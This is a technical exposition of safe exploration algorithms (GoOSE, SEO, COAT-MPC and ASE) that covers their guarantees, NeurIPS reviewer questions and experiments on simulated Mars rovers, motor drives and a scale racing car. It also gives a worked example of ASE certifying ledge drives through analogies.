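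GoOSE can drop a target because ε is too large. If q(3) were 0.55, knowing that value exactly would certify cell 4, because 0.55 − 0.5 is above zero. But the reading only gives bounds of 0.45 and 0.65. The lower bound is too low to certify cell 4, and the upper bound minus ε is too low to keep it in the optimistic set. GoOSE therefore gives up on the cell, although it could have certified it with a more accurate sensor and a smaller ε.

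Ruling out a target took few measurements here because a corridor has only one way through. On open ground, it can take many more measurements than certifying a target, which requires only one safe route. If a ring of steep ground surrounds an interesting rock, GoOSE has to keep measuring until no part of the ring could still be a safe way in. With the rock at the centre, that may mean driving all the way round.

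### Designing the priority heuristic

The designer builds a heuristic by assigning a positive weight to each possible move. GoOSE then searches the optimistic set for the path to the target with the lowest total weight. A point with no path to the target through this set gets the lowest possible priority. Turchetta and colleagues suggest two kinds of weight.

The cost can increase with the distance between neighbouring points, which favours paths made of short steps that are easier to certify. For example, if the cost is the squared distance, three steps of length 1 have a total cost of 3 and a single step of length 2 has a cost of 4, so the search selects the longer route with shorter steps.

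Alternatively, the cost can be one divided by the mutual information between a point and the target. Mutual information measures how much a reading at the point would reveal about the target, so the path runs through informative points. The two costs can produce different paths, for instance when a distant slope closely resembles the target under the kernel but the ground between them is hard to certify.

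A rover with a fixed destination needs no oracle, and its heuristic can also include the distance to a point. For each uncertified point, Turchetta and colleagues estimate the length of a route from the start to the destination through that point. They add the length of the certified path to a neighbour of the point to κ times an optimistic estimate of the remaining length, with κ above 1. Suppose one point is 10 metres from the start and 4 from the destination, and another is 4 metres from the start and 9 from the destination. Without the extra weight (κ = 1), the totals are 14 and 13, so the second point ranks higher. With κ = 2 they are 18 and 22, so the first point ranks higher because it is nearer the destination. A large κ therefore helps the rover find some safe path early, and it can use later measurements to look for a shorter one.

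This is close to A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths that examines the most promising routes first. A* usually works on a known map, but GoOSE has to measure the ground as it searches, and a measurement can rule out a route that looked promising.

A poor heuristic makes GoOSE take more measurements but does not make it less safe. In the mirrored corridor, a heuristic that ranked cells farthest from the target highest would send GoOSE left and make it measure the same eight cells as the boundary-driven rule, but GoOSE would still certify cell 5. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses the same combination of ranked targets and expanders for machines whose moves have random outcomes.

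### The main theorem

Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE is safe and that it finishes, assuming that the set of points is finite. They also make the familiar assumptions of limits B and L on q, noise described by σ, and a safe seed set that allows travel between any two of its points, as in SafeMDP. They use the multiplier b with the constant 4.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every point that GoOSE visits is then safe, whatever the heuristic. In addition, let N be the number of points that a system with perfect measurements could certify, reach and return from. At the latest when the number of safety measurements t satisfies

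t ≥ C·N·b²·γ/ε², with the same C as for full expansion,

the optimistic set lies entirely inside the certified set. No open cases are left at that stage, because every point that could still be safe and reachable has a certificate. The certified set then contains everything that full exploration could certify at accuracy ε.

SafeMDP's proof relied on always measuring the expander with the widest gap, so it did not cover an algorithm that picks expanders by rank. The new proof counts measurements point by point. Suppose GoOSE has measured one point n times and the gap there is now w. The squares of the gaps at all the measured points, added up over the whole run, come to at most C·b²·γ. Since gaps never widen, the n measurements at this point account for at least n·w² of that total, so

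w ≤ √(C·b²·γ/n)

The gap is therefore at most ε once n reaches C·b²·γ/ε², and GoOSE never measures the point again after that. There are at most N points to measure, so the total number of measurements is at most N·C·b²·γ/ε². This bound does not depend on the order of the measurements, so it holds for any heuristic.

GoOSE postpones measurements at low-ranked expanders rather than skipping them. It uses the whole optimistic set to decide when to drop a target, and that set takes every certified point into account. It also cannot run out of measurements while a target is undecided. If the system can pick any point next, this follows from the completeness argument for full expansion, with u − ε in place of q − ε. Once no expander at any rank has a gap above ε, the lower bounds already certify everything in the optimistic set.

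### What the oracle gets

A corollary of the theorem applies to deterministic oracles, which always make the same proposal given the same observations. For such an oracle, there is a fixed set S such that the proposals the system evaluates are the ones the oracle would have made if it had been given S at the start. S contains every point that full exploration could certify at accuracy ε, and no point that would fail with perfect measurements.

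This lets a designer reuse known results about the oracle. Some optimisers have a no-regret guarantee, which means that their average shortfall from the best available value shrinks towards zero as evaluations continue. Such an optimiser keeps its guarantee when used with GoOSE, but the best value is now taken over S. GoOSE also requires a limited number of safety measurements, which can still take up a large share of the total resources if measuring q uses as many as evaluating f.

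The corollary appears to hold only for oracles whose choice stays the same when an option they did not choose is removed, a condition the paper does not state. An oracle that proposes the highest-scoring point meets this condition, because removing other points does not change which point scores highest. An oracle that proposes the middle of the permitted range is also deterministic but fails the condition. In the corridor it would start with cell 0, but if only cells −10 to 3 had been available from the start, it would have started with cell −3 or −4. Many standard optimisers meet the condition, including the rule that picks the highest upper bound, which Turchetta and colleagues use in their own optimisation tests.

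### Why the theorem does not show a saving

The limit on measurements is practically the same as for boundary-driven exploration, with N in place of N + 1. With σ = 1, γ = 5 and b ≈ 15 as before, and with N = 100 and ε = 0.1, it allows about 1.3 million measurements at each point and 130 million in total. The earlier figure of 25 million for full expansion was lower only because it used the smaller multiplier from Chowdhury and Gopalan's own theorem.

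N is also a count of grid points, so a finer grid raises the limit even though the ground has not changed. In two dimensions, halving the spacing makes N about four times as large. Prajapat and colleagues later proved a limit that does not depend on a grid.

Turchetta and colleagues say that GoOSE keeps the guarantees of earlier methods and needs far fewer samples in practice, but they do not claim a better worst case. They note that it reaches the limit only if the oracle's proposals require it. In some cases, no method of this kind could do better. An oracle meant to learn about the whole safe region will eventually propose points everywhere in it, and a target behind a long winding passage may require measurements along most of the certifiable ground. To prove a saving, a theorem would need assumptions about the target, such as a short safe path to it, and about how well the heuristic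 finds that path. This theorem makes neither assumption, so the evidence that GoOSE saves measurements is experimental.

### The reviewers' questions

Three reviewers assessed the paper by Turchetta and colleagues for the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. All three saw merit in it, and two asked questions relevant to anyone who wants to use the algorithm.

One reviewer praised the idea of adding safety to any existing algorithm, but found the paper hard to read and asked how much computation safe expansion takes and how easily the certified and optimistic sets can be kept up to date. The concern is reasonable, because after each measurement GoOSE has to update the Gaussian process, extend both sets until they stop growing, check which points it can reach and return from, and search for shortest paths. If half of a 50-by-50 grid is certified, comparing every certified point with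 every uncertified one covers about 1.6 million pairs, and GoOSE may have to repeat this several times per measurement. In a reply published by NeurIPS, Turchetta and colleagues said that the update takes little computation because only a few edges of the graph change at each iteration, and promised details of an efficient implementation. That answer is plausible for a rover, where each state has a few neighbours, but less convincing for problems where any point may follow any other, because the graph then has an edge between every pair of points. In their own optimisation tests, they avoided having so many edges by linking each point only to its immediate neighbours.

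Another reviewer's main concern was a 2017 method by Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues for learning to control a system while keeping it stable. The GoOSE paper says this line of work could benefit from goal-directed exploration. The reviewer asked whether the theoretical guarantees reflect that advantage and, if not, why the paper had no experiment to show it. The authors replied that the two methods share their statistical tools and differ mainly in how they explore. The 2017 method guarantees safety in a continuous space but divides the space into a grid to analyse exploration, so the authors regard it as an extension of SafeOpt and SafeMDP.

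That explains how the methods differ, but it does not show that GoOSE is better. The theorem does not give a faster rate, and the published experiments compare GoOSE with SafeOpt, StageOpt, SafeMDP and one other algorithm, but not with the 2017 method.

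## What goal direction saved: simulated rovers and the tuning of real controllers

GoOSE's theorem does not guarantee any saving over boundary-driven exploration, so the case for the algorithm depends on experiments. Turchetta and colleagues published three sets of experiments in 2019, one on optimising functions and two on finding paths. In all three, they used no Lipschitz constant and fixed the multiplier at 3, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to these experiments.

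### Optimising random functions

The first set of experiments compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions over a line of 200 points and 10 over a 25-by-25 grid. All the functions came from the Gaussian process that the algorithms assumed. Each function was both the objective and the safety function, so a point was safe if its value was at least zero, and the task was to find the highest value. GoOSE's oracle was GP-UCB, which picks the point with the highest upper bound.

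Turchetta and colleagues scored the algorithms by average regret, which is how far the measured points fall short, on average, of the best value that full exploration could certify. The average included safety measurements as well as evaluations of the objective. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than either rival's. Its lead was larger in two dimensions, where more of the edge of the safe region is irrelevant to the optimum.

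Scoring by average regret favours GoOSE, because measurements at the edge have values near zero here. Suppose the best value is 2, and a method takes half its measurements at the edge and half at the optimum. Its average regret is about 1, even though it has found the best point. That penalty is fair in a clinic, where the patient undergoes every trial, but it matters much less to an engineer who only wants a good final setting.

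### Finding a path across a map

The other two sets used SafeMDP as the benchmark. SafeMDP cannot take a target into account, so the test was how many samples it needed before its certified set happened to contain a path from the start to the target. A third algorithm, SEO, takes a goal into account but is not guaranteed to find a path.

Turchetta and colleagues first generated 800 grid worlds, 100 at each of eight sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 tiles. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE.

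They then used terrain maps of 16 places on Mars, with 10-metre steps and sides of 1 to 1.5 kilometres. Each map had four pairs of start and target, which gave 64 scenarios. The slope limit was again 25°. They set the length scale and variance for each site from 1,000 noisy measurements at random places on the map. In practice, these measurements could come from satellite images. The table gives geometric means of the results as percentages of SafeMDP's figures.

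| Measure | GoOSE | SEO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples to the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Exploration cost (travel) | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

If each iteration takes one sample, GoOSE's total computing time was about 11% of SafeMDP's (0.300 × 0.378), and SEO's was about twice SafeMDP's. This partly answers the reviewer who asked how much computation safe expansion takes, at least for maps where each state has only four neighbours.

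GoOSE needs fewer samples both because it directs exploration toward a goal and because it extends the certified set faster, and the experiments do not separate these two effects.

The Mars test was also easier than the 2016 test in one respect. The slope limit now applied to downhill steps as well as uphill ones, so the rover could always leave a place the way it had come, and the check for a way back never ruled anything out. The rover also always moved as intended, and GoOSE does worse when moves go wrong.

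### Why fewer samples did not mean less driving

SEO needed more samples than GoOSE but about 18 times less travel. The two algorithms choose their next measurement in very different ways.

Wachi, Sui and colleagues introduced SEO in 2018, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*. SEO sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain. At every step, it makes an optimistic plan that treats all uncertain states as safe and a pessimistic plan that treats them as unsafe. It then considers only moves to certified states and picks the one with the highest weighted average of the two plans' values.

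Suppose one move is worth 10 under both plans, while another is worth 6 under the pessimistic plan and 18 under the optimistic one. With equal weights the averages are 10 and 12, so the rover takes the second move, which might lead to something valuable. If measurements then show that the uncertain ground is unsafe, the second move is worth 6 under both plans and the rover prefers the first. The computing time is long because the method makes two full plans at every step.

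SEO's plans include the travel to each measurement, so it takes a distant one only if it is worth the drive. GoOSE's ranking in these tests did not account for the rover's position. If there are two routes to the target, one starting 50 metres to the left and the other 50 metres to the right, a bad reading on the left makes the right-hand route rank higher, so the rover drives 100 metres to take a reading there. If that reading is also bad, the rover may drive 100 metres back. Ten such readings would require about a kilometre of driving, even if each was the most relevant one available.

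The simulated rover drove about 42% as far per sample with GoOSE as with SafeMDP, and less than 2% as far with SEO. Turchetta and colleagues say that GoOSE could easily account for travel by giving lower priority to points far from the rover, but they report no test of this change.

For a rover short of energy, SEO would have been the better choice on these maps, as long as it found a path. Wachi and colleagues proved that the values SEO uses become accurate in the long run, but not how long this takes. Turchetta and colleagues point out that SEO may never find a path even when one exists, and their results do not show whether this happened.

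Wachi and colleagues' tests show how much a rover gains from knowing its goal. In one, a rover explored an area of 1.75 by 1.75 kilometres around Holden Crater on Mars and earned a point for each step inside a region of scientific interest, whose location it did not know in advance. SEO earned 67 points and SafeMDP none. A planner that knew which ground was safe earned 78, and one that also knew where the points were earned 458. Most of SEO's shortfall therefore came from not knowing where to go. It had no reason to prefer one direction until it found the region, so it moved at random. In the GoOSE tests, the rover knew its target from the start.

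*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents SNO-MDP, a later method that goes back to exploring and optimising in separate steps. The paper also tests the method on Mars terrain.

### Tuning a motor as conditions change

Controller tuning is one of the main practical uses of safe optimisation. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists applications to quadrotors, legged robots and a rotational drive. The drive example comes from *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), in which König, Turchetta and colleagues adapted GoOSE to retune a machine while it runs.

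The drive is a motor that turns an axis to a precise position. Tuning its controller means choosing two gains and a time constant. The goal is to keep the average position error small while keeping vibration and the largest position error within limits. A bad setting can make the machine vibrate dangerously. The system can switch directly between any two settings, so it doesn't need a path through other settings to reach one or return from it.

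König and colleagues identified four obstacles to using the original GoOSE for this job, and changed the algorithm to deal with each.

- **The Lipschitz constant is unknown.** They certified settings from the confidence bounds alone. To judge how far a measurement could extend the safe region, they replaced L with the slope that the Gaussian process estimates at the measured setting. For example, with an upper bound of 0.6 and an accuracy ε of 0.1, a worst-case L of 0.5 gives a reach of 1 unit. An estimated slope of 0.1 gives a reach of 5.
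- **A fine grid over all settings is too large.** They searched for the next proposal with a particle swarm, a set of trial points that move through the space of settings, each drawn towards the best position it has found and the best the whole swarm has found. The trial points exist only in the computer, and the drive never runs them during the search. A coarser grid remains for the certified set and its edge.
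- **Computing the whole optimistic set takes too long.** The swarm instead checks each trial point as it goes. A point counts if it is certified, or if a measurement at some uncertain setting on the edge could certify it in one step.
- **The machine changes.** They added a task parameter, a number that describes the current conditions, such as the load. The model treats measurements under similar conditions as more informative. The seed set must contain a safe setting for every condition that might occur.

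When a proposal is not certified, the algorithm measures the edge settings that could help certify it, choosing the nearest first instead of using the priority heuristic.

None of these shortcuts lets the algorithm try an uncertified setting. But the algorithm wastes measurements on a setting it cannot certify if the estimated slope is too low, and can reject a setting it could have certified if the estimate is too high. GoOSE's proof of complete exploration therefore no longer applies.

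In simulation, König and colleagues compared their version of GoOSE with constrained Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a safe setting but may try unsafe ones on the way. Over 10 runs, both methods found equally good settings. GoOSE took a median of 35.5 iterations and never broke a limit, while the other method took 18 and broke a limit in 27.8% of its iterations. Safety therefore roughly doubled the number of iterations. The experiment does not show what goal direction saved, because it did not include SafeOpt or StageOpt.

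The adaptive tests also had no violations. In one simulation, the researchers doubled the drive's moment of inertia and later changed it back, and in another they slowly increased the friction. On the real drive, they changed one of the controller's fixed gains every 50 iterations. The algorithm had not settled on an answer after 50 iterations with the first value, but needed only 16 with the last. When they wrapped elastic bands around the axis to add friction, the algorithm returned to nearly its earlier accuracy within 10 iterations.

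The task parameter was essential for safety, because a certificate for a setting is valid only under the conditions in which the system took its measurements. When König and colleagues repeated the simulations without it, the algorithm certified aggressive settings because the load was heavy and damped the vibrations. It kept using those settings after the load became lighter, and broke both limits several times.

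### A simpler version and a boundary-driven rival

The coarser grid still caused problems. In *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems*, König, Krishnadas and colleagues (2024) call the 2021 version impractical when there are many settings or a lot of data to process in real time. Their new version drops the search for expanders and tries the certified setting with the smallest lower bound on cost. The designer chooses the model's starting assumptions so that unexplored settings look at least as good as any measured one, which draws the search outwards. They tested it on a nanometre-precision motion system of a kind used in the semiconductor industry.

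This is close to SAFE-UCB, the rule that sometimes got stuck at a local peak in the SafeOpt experiments. Separate models for cost and safety make getting stuck less likely, because a setting near the safety limit can still have a low cost. But the algorithm no longer has a target outside the certified set to lead it through poor settings, so its performance depends heavily on how well the designer chooses the starting assumptions.

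Boundary-driven exploration has also improved. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) rewrote SafeOpt so that a numerical solver finds the next measurement instead of searching a grid. They compared it with the 2021 algorithm by König and colleagues. On an industrial motion system, they report 30% better tracking than a state-of-the-art safe learning algorithm, and one-seventh of the computation of methods that search a whole grid. When there are only a few settings to tune, a better solver can evidently matter more than choosing measurements with the goal in mind.

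### COAT-MPC: tuning a racing car

Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025) applied goal direction to model predictive control (MPC) in *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*. An MPC controller repeatedly predicts what the machine will do over a short period and picks the inputs with the lowest predicted cost. The cost is a weighted sum of competing aims, such as making fast progress and staying near the middle of the track. Engineers usually find the weights by trial and error, and bad weights can make a racing car crawl or stop.

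The COAT-MPC algorithm tunes the weights while keeping performance above a threshold. For the car, performance is the negative lap time, and no lap may take longer than the first lap's time multiplied by a chosen factor. The safety function q is therefore the margin by which a lap beats this limit. Since the aim is the fastest lap, q is also the objective.

Each round works as follows:

1. The goal is the combination of weights in the optimistic set with the highest upper bound.
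2. If the goal is certified and the gap between its bounds is below ε, the algorithm stops and recommends it.
3. If the goal is certified but its gap is still ε or more, the car drives a lap with those weights.
4. If the goal is not certified, the car drives a lap with the nearest certified weights whose gap is at least ε.
5. The algorithm updates both sets and chooses a new goal.

GoOSE keeps a target until it has certified it or ruled it out, whereas COAT-MPC chooses its target again after every lap. COAT-MPC also skips GoOSE's test for expanders and measures as close to the goal as it safely can.

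With probability at least 1 − δ, every combination that COAT-MPC tries meets the threshold, and its final recommendation is within ε of the best that full exploration could certify. It gets there in at most n measurements, where

n ≤ C·b²·γ/ε²

This limit is the same as GoOSE's but without the factor N, the number of safely reachable grid points. With the values from the earlier example, it is about 1.3 million measurements, a hundredth of GoOSE's limit, and it stays the same however fine the grid is.

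The factor N disappears because COAT-MPC only measures where the gap is at least ε. The squares of the gaps over n measurements therefore add up to at least n·ε², while the sum used in GoOSE's proof cannot exceed C·b²·γ. GoOSE also measures only where the gap is above ε, so the same argument appears to remove N from its limit. The argument does not use the goal, so the better limit is not evidence for goal direction either.

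Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues tested COAT-MPC in a racing simulator and on a 1:28 scale radio-controlled car, tuning two weights with 10,000 possible combinations. They compared it with SafeOpt, constrained expected improvement (which accounts for the probability of a violation but does not guarantee safety) and three methods that ignore the threshold (GP-UCB, weighted maximum likelihood and confidence region Bayesian optimisation). They ran each method five times in simulation. On the car, they ran only the four methods with the fewest violations, three times each.

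| Method | Violations per run, simulation | Fastest lap, simulation | Violations per run, car | Fastest lap, car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COAT-MPC | 0 | 4.68 s | 0.33 | 6.49 s |
| SafeOpt | 1.8 | 4.71 s | 5.33 | 6.52 s |
| Weighted maximum likelihood | 2.83 | 4.71 s | 6.66 | 6.95 s |
| GP-UCB | 5.2 | 4.68 s | 7.0 | 6.82 s |
| Constrained expected improvement | 7.0 | 4.68 s | – | – |
| Confidence region Bayesian optimisation | 16.4 | 4.71 s | – | – |

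COAT-MPC stopped by itself after an average of 28 iterations in simulation and about 22 on the car, while the other methods used all 70. SafeOpt therefore had more chances to break the threshold, but on the car it also broke it at a higher rate, in 16 of 210 iterations (7.6%) compared with 1 of 65 (1.5%) for COAT-MPC. Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues suggest that an outside factor, such as noise in the car's position estimate, may have caused COAT-MPC's one violation.

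SafeOpt relies on the same kind of confidence bounds, so it should also have had almost no violations if the bounds had held. The experiments fixed β at 5, which makes the multiplier about 2.2, far below the theorem's value. The racing results therefore suggest that edge measurements can be riskier in practice when the bounds are too narrow, unlike the results of SafeOpt's film-rating test. The evidence is still thin, with three runs on the car.

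The tests did not compare COAT-MPC with GoOSE, so they do not show whether COAT-MPC improves on it. Both methods use a grid, which limits how many weights they can tune.

### What determines the saving

Goal direction saves measurements when much of the safe set is irrelevant to the goal. On open, safe ground, the irrelevant share grows with the distance to the target. If each reading certifies 100 square metres and the target is 100 metres away, a method that expands equally in all directions takes about 314 readings to reach it, because it certifies a disc of about 31,400 square metres. Certifying a strip 20 metres wide to the target takes 20 readings. At 200 metres, the counts are about 1,257 and 40, so the ratio between them doubles from about 16 to about 31.

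The measured savings were much smaller, by a factor of 2.5 in the grid worlds and 3.3 on Mars. One likely reason is that hazards force detours, and GoOSE has to take measurements to rule out the direct route. Another is that the edge of the map limits how far SafeMDP can go in the wrong direction. Turchetta and colleagues attribute the larger saving on Mars to the larger maps, which fits the second explanation.

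Goal direction saves little when the only safe route is a long winding passage or when the task is to map everything. In controller tuning, the safe set may be so small that a few measurements cover most of it, however they are chosen.

In COAT-MPC's simulation, most combinations of weights met the threshold, and competing methods had slightly lower total regret over the first 30 iterations. There was little danger to avoid, so COAT-MPC's caution increased its regret. On the real car, far fewer combinations met the threshold, and COAT-MPC had the lowest total regret. Regret also includes the laps lost to bad settings, so this advantage came partly from avoiding violations, not only from skipping irrelevant measurements.

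## ASE: certifying unknown actions by analogy with known ones

In the GoOSE tests the rover always moved as intended, and only had to learn whether each move was safe. A rover on loose ground may instead know from a map exactly where a cliff is, but not how likely it is to slide over the edge when it drives alongside. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) introduced an algorithm for this case, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). It tries actions where they can do no harm and uses the results to certify similar actions elsewhere.

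### Unknown movements and known dangers

ASE works on a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting when outcomes depend partly on chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state-action pair (s, a), a probability T(s′ | s, a) of ending up in each state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each pair has a reward, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies an action for every state.

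The probabilities T are unknown when ASE starts. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* addresses the opposite case, where the randomness in the system's movements is known but the locations of the hazards are not.

Actions with random outcomes are harder to certify. If a drive has a 0.1% chance of ending in a fall, a rover that repeats it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of falling. ASE's safety guarantee covers the whole run, however long it lasts, so a state-action pair that it certifies must have no chance of a harmful outcome. Every possible outcome must also leave the rover in a state where it has another certified action and can get back to the seed set.

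No amount of data can prove that a probability is exactly zero, so the certificate needs a floor, which is a known minimum probability for any outcome that can happen. If the floor is 10% and a rover can slide in a given place, it has less than a 0.1% chance of completing 66 drives there without sliding (0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.00095). After 66 drives without a slide, it can therefore conclude with high confidence that it cannot slide there. But the rover cannot run this test beside a cliff, because a single slide would destroy it.

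### What an analogy says

An analogy function supplies the missing link between safe ground and dangerous ground. For two state-action pairs, it specifies which outcomes correspond and how far their probabilities can differ. Sliding one cell downhill on the plateau, for example, corresponds to sliding one cell downhill at the cliff. If α(s′) is the outcome of the second pair that corresponds to outcome s′ of the first, the analogy guarantees that

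Σ |T(s′ | s, a) − T(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ

where the sum runs over all outcomes s′. A Δ of zero means that the two pairs behave identically. A Δ of 2 says nothing, because two sets of probabilities can never differ by more than that in total.

If the data determine the second pair's probabilities to within a total error of w, they determine the first pair's to within w + Δ. The error for any single outcome is at most half that total, because probabilities sum to 1 and any overestimates must be balanced by equal underestimates.

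Suppose the rover has never slid on a stretch of gravel, so its estimated slide rate there is zero, with w = 0.06. If Δ = 0.08, the slide rate on the matching gravel near the cliff is at most (0.06 + 0.08)/2 = 7%. This is below the floor of 10%, so the rover can rule out sliding near the cliff without having been there.

Δ plays the same role here as L·d in the Lipschitz step, but analogies do not have to depend on distance. Two patches of gravel at opposite ends of a map can be close analogues, while observing gravel gives no information about the ice beside it. Unlike the Gaussian process methods, ASE therefore does not need neighbouring points to be similarly safe.

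### How ASE chooses what to practise

ASE starts with a seed set of state-action pairs that are safe and allow travel between any two of their states. It then works as follows:

1. It computes the best policy for the task under optimistic assumptions, which is called the goal policy.
2. It lists all the state-action pairs that the goal policy might use, allowing for every chance outcome.
3. If it has certified all of them, it follows the goal policy.
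4. Otherwise, it tries certified pairs whose analogies bear on the uncertified ones, and updates its estimates.
5. If some pairs on the list turn out to be unsafe, it excludes them and computes a new goal policy.

For step 1, Roderick and colleagues use model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman analysed in 2008. MBIE keeps a confidence interval around the transition probabilities of each state-action pair, and plans with the probabilities in that interval that give the highest value. A route the system knows little about therefore looks attractive until more data lower its estimated value.

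MBIE serves the same purpose in ASE as the oracle does in GoOSE, but it proposes a whole policy rather than a single point. The system may follow any of the policy's branches, depending on chance, so ASE must certify all of them before the system starts.

Step 4 can involve pairs that the goal policy would never use. For example, to certify driving onto a ledge, ASE must also certify a way back off it, even if the goal policy only drives forwards.

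The goal policy is certified only for the states it can reach from the starting point, and the system may be outside those states after practising. ASE therefore uses a separate switching policy to take the system through certified state-action pairs to one of those states, where the goal policy takes over.

### A slippery ledge

A rover's goal is a rock at the far end of a cliff. Two ledges lead there, each one cell wide and directly above the drop. The shorter ledge takes four eastward drives over ice, and the longer one takes seven over gravel. The ground slopes towards the cliff. When the rover drives straight up or down the slope, it moves exactly one cell, but when it drives across the slope, it may also slide one cell downhill.

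The seed set consists of moves on a wide plateau, far enough from the edge that a slide does no harm. The plateau has patches of ice, gravel and sand. The analogy function links drives in the same direction on the same surface, with Δ = 0.08, so their slide rates differ by at most 4 percentage points. The floor is again 10%. The rover's true slide rate is 30% on ice and zero on gravel and sand.

With no data, the optimistic assumption is that neither surface is slippery, so the goal policy takes the icy ledge. The four drives on the ledge are uncertified, so the rover goes to a patch of ice on the plateau and drives across it until it slides, which takes about three attempts on average. One slide shows that sliding is possible on the plateau's ice, so the slide rate there is at least 10%. The rate on the ledge must then be at least 6%, which rules out the ledge because any rate above zero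 is too high there.

The new goal policy takes the gravel ledge. The rover goes to the plateau's gravel and drives back and forth between two neighbouring cells, completing 66 drives in each direction without a slide. It tests the westward direction too because it has to be able to return from the rock. If the rover could slide on the gravel ledge at all, the slide rate there would be at least 10%. The plateau's rate would then be at least 6%, and because any nonzero rate there must also be at least 10%, it would be at least 10%. The chance of 66 drives without a slide would then be below 0.1% for each direction.

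This certifies all seven eastward and all seven westward drives together. The switching policy takes the rover from the practice ground to the start of the ledge, and the goal policy takes it to the rock. The rover has practised about 135 times in total, never on a ledge.

The count of 66 is low because the calculation uses both the floor on the plateau and the absence of slides. With two possible outcomes and the same 0.1% chance of error, general confidence intervals like those used in MBIE would need about 1,060 clean drives in each direction to bring the bound on the ledge's slide rate below 10%.

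The rover has learned nothing about sand, because neither ledge has any. Roderick and colleagues also considered an undirected version of ASE, which uses the same analogies and certificates but expands the safe set regardless of the goal. Here it would also practise on the sand, which would take another 132 drives. Ten more harmless surfaces like it would add 1,320 drives.

A larger plateau with the same three surfaces would require no extra practice, because the analogies already cover the new ground. For GoOSE, by contrast, larger maps probably increased the saving. When the analogies are strong, the saving depends on how many irrelevant *kinds* of action there are, but if the analogies weaken with distance, it also depends on the area.

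### Two guarantees in one theorem

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ASE both avoids every unsafe state-action pair and takes only a limited number of clearly suboptimal steps.

A step counts as suboptimal if ASE's expected total discounted reward from then on is more than ε below that of the best safe policy from the same state. For example, if the best safe policy's expected total is 5.0 and ε is 0.1, a step is suboptimal when ASE's expected total is below 4.9. Steps spent practicing are usually suboptimal, because the rover could have been driving to the rock instead.

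As with GoOSE, ASE must be compared with the best that the algorithm could certify, which for ASE depends on the seed set and the analogies. The comparison excludes a route over a solid bridge if the analogies give no information about the bridge.

Up to a constant factor, the authors' poster gives the limit on suboptimal steps as

H·m·|S|·|A|·ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))

with m ≈ |S|/ε² + ln(|S||A|/ε)/ε². |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. H is the communication time, which is roughly how long the system needs to travel between states. The quantity m can be read as the number of trials that one pair may need.

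This is a PAC-MDP guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The guarantee is valuable because the limit is polynomial, meaning it contains only fixed powers of quantities such as |S| and 1/ε. Random exploration can do far worse. Suppose that in each cell of a 20-cell corridor, one action moves the rover forward and another sends it back to the start. A rover that chooses at random needs about two million steps on average to get through, and every extra cell doubles that number.

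The polynomial limit can still be large. With 100 states, four actions, H = 20, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 40 billion steps before including the constant factor. Halving ε multiplies the limit by about eight.

The limit also doesn't restrict when the suboptimal steps happen. They may be spread over a long run, for instance if the system rarely visits the place where it still has something to learn.

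Like the theorem for GoOSE, this one does not show that directing exploration toward the goal reduces how much is needed. Its bound includes the factors |S|, |A| and m, so it is large enough to allow for trying every state-action pair in the MDP, even those irrelevant to the task.

Safety depends on the seed set, the analogy function and the floor being correct. As in SafeMDP, the agent must be able to return, so it may not enter a safe destination that has no exit, even if that destination would earn the highest reward.

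### Results in simulation

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on small simulated tasks, including Discrete Platformer, a simplified platform game with a finite number of states. They counted the suboptimal steps each algorithm took during training. They compared ASE with MBIE on its own, which has no safety rule, and with Safe R-Max, a version of R-Max restricted to safe actions. R-Max is a standard algorithm that treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward.

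ASE never entered an unsafe state in these tests, and it took far fewer suboptimal actions than the other safe algorithms. Roderick and colleagues say it is significantly more sample-efficient because it focuses on the states that matter for the task.

The comparison with Safe R-Max cannot establish that alone, because the two algorithms differ in how they plan as well as where they explore. Undirected ASE is the proper control because it uses the same data in the same way as ordinary ASE, so any difference between them comes from the choice of what to practise. The comparisons between GoOSE and SafeMDP had no such control.

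The absence of accidents in simulation is limited evidence that ASE would be safe on a real machine. The researchers write the simulation's rules of movement, so they can derive a correct analogy function from them. The tests show that ASE uses correct analogies well, but they don't measure how often a designer would get the analogies right for a real machine.

### Where a correct analogy function would come from

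A full analogy function is a lot to specify. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 state-action pairs and 79,800 possible comparisons between them. In practice, a designer would sort the pairs into a small number of types, such as 12 types for three surfaces and four directions of travel, and then specify only how much behaviour can vary within each type.

Symmetry is the most dependable basis for the analogy function. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor behaves the same from day to day, and a wheeled robot on a uniform floor behaves the same in every part of the room. On natural ground, the designer would need a classifier, such as one that tells gravel from ice in camera images, and errors in the classifier would make the analogy function less reliable.

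Data can help to set Δ, but the rover can collect it only in safe places. It could measure its slide rate on several patches of gravel across the plateau. If the rates all lie within 2 percentage points of one another, a limit of 4 points seems cautious. But the gravel at the cliff may be looser because it is at the edge, and the rover can't test the analogy there without taking the action that the analogy is supposed to certify.

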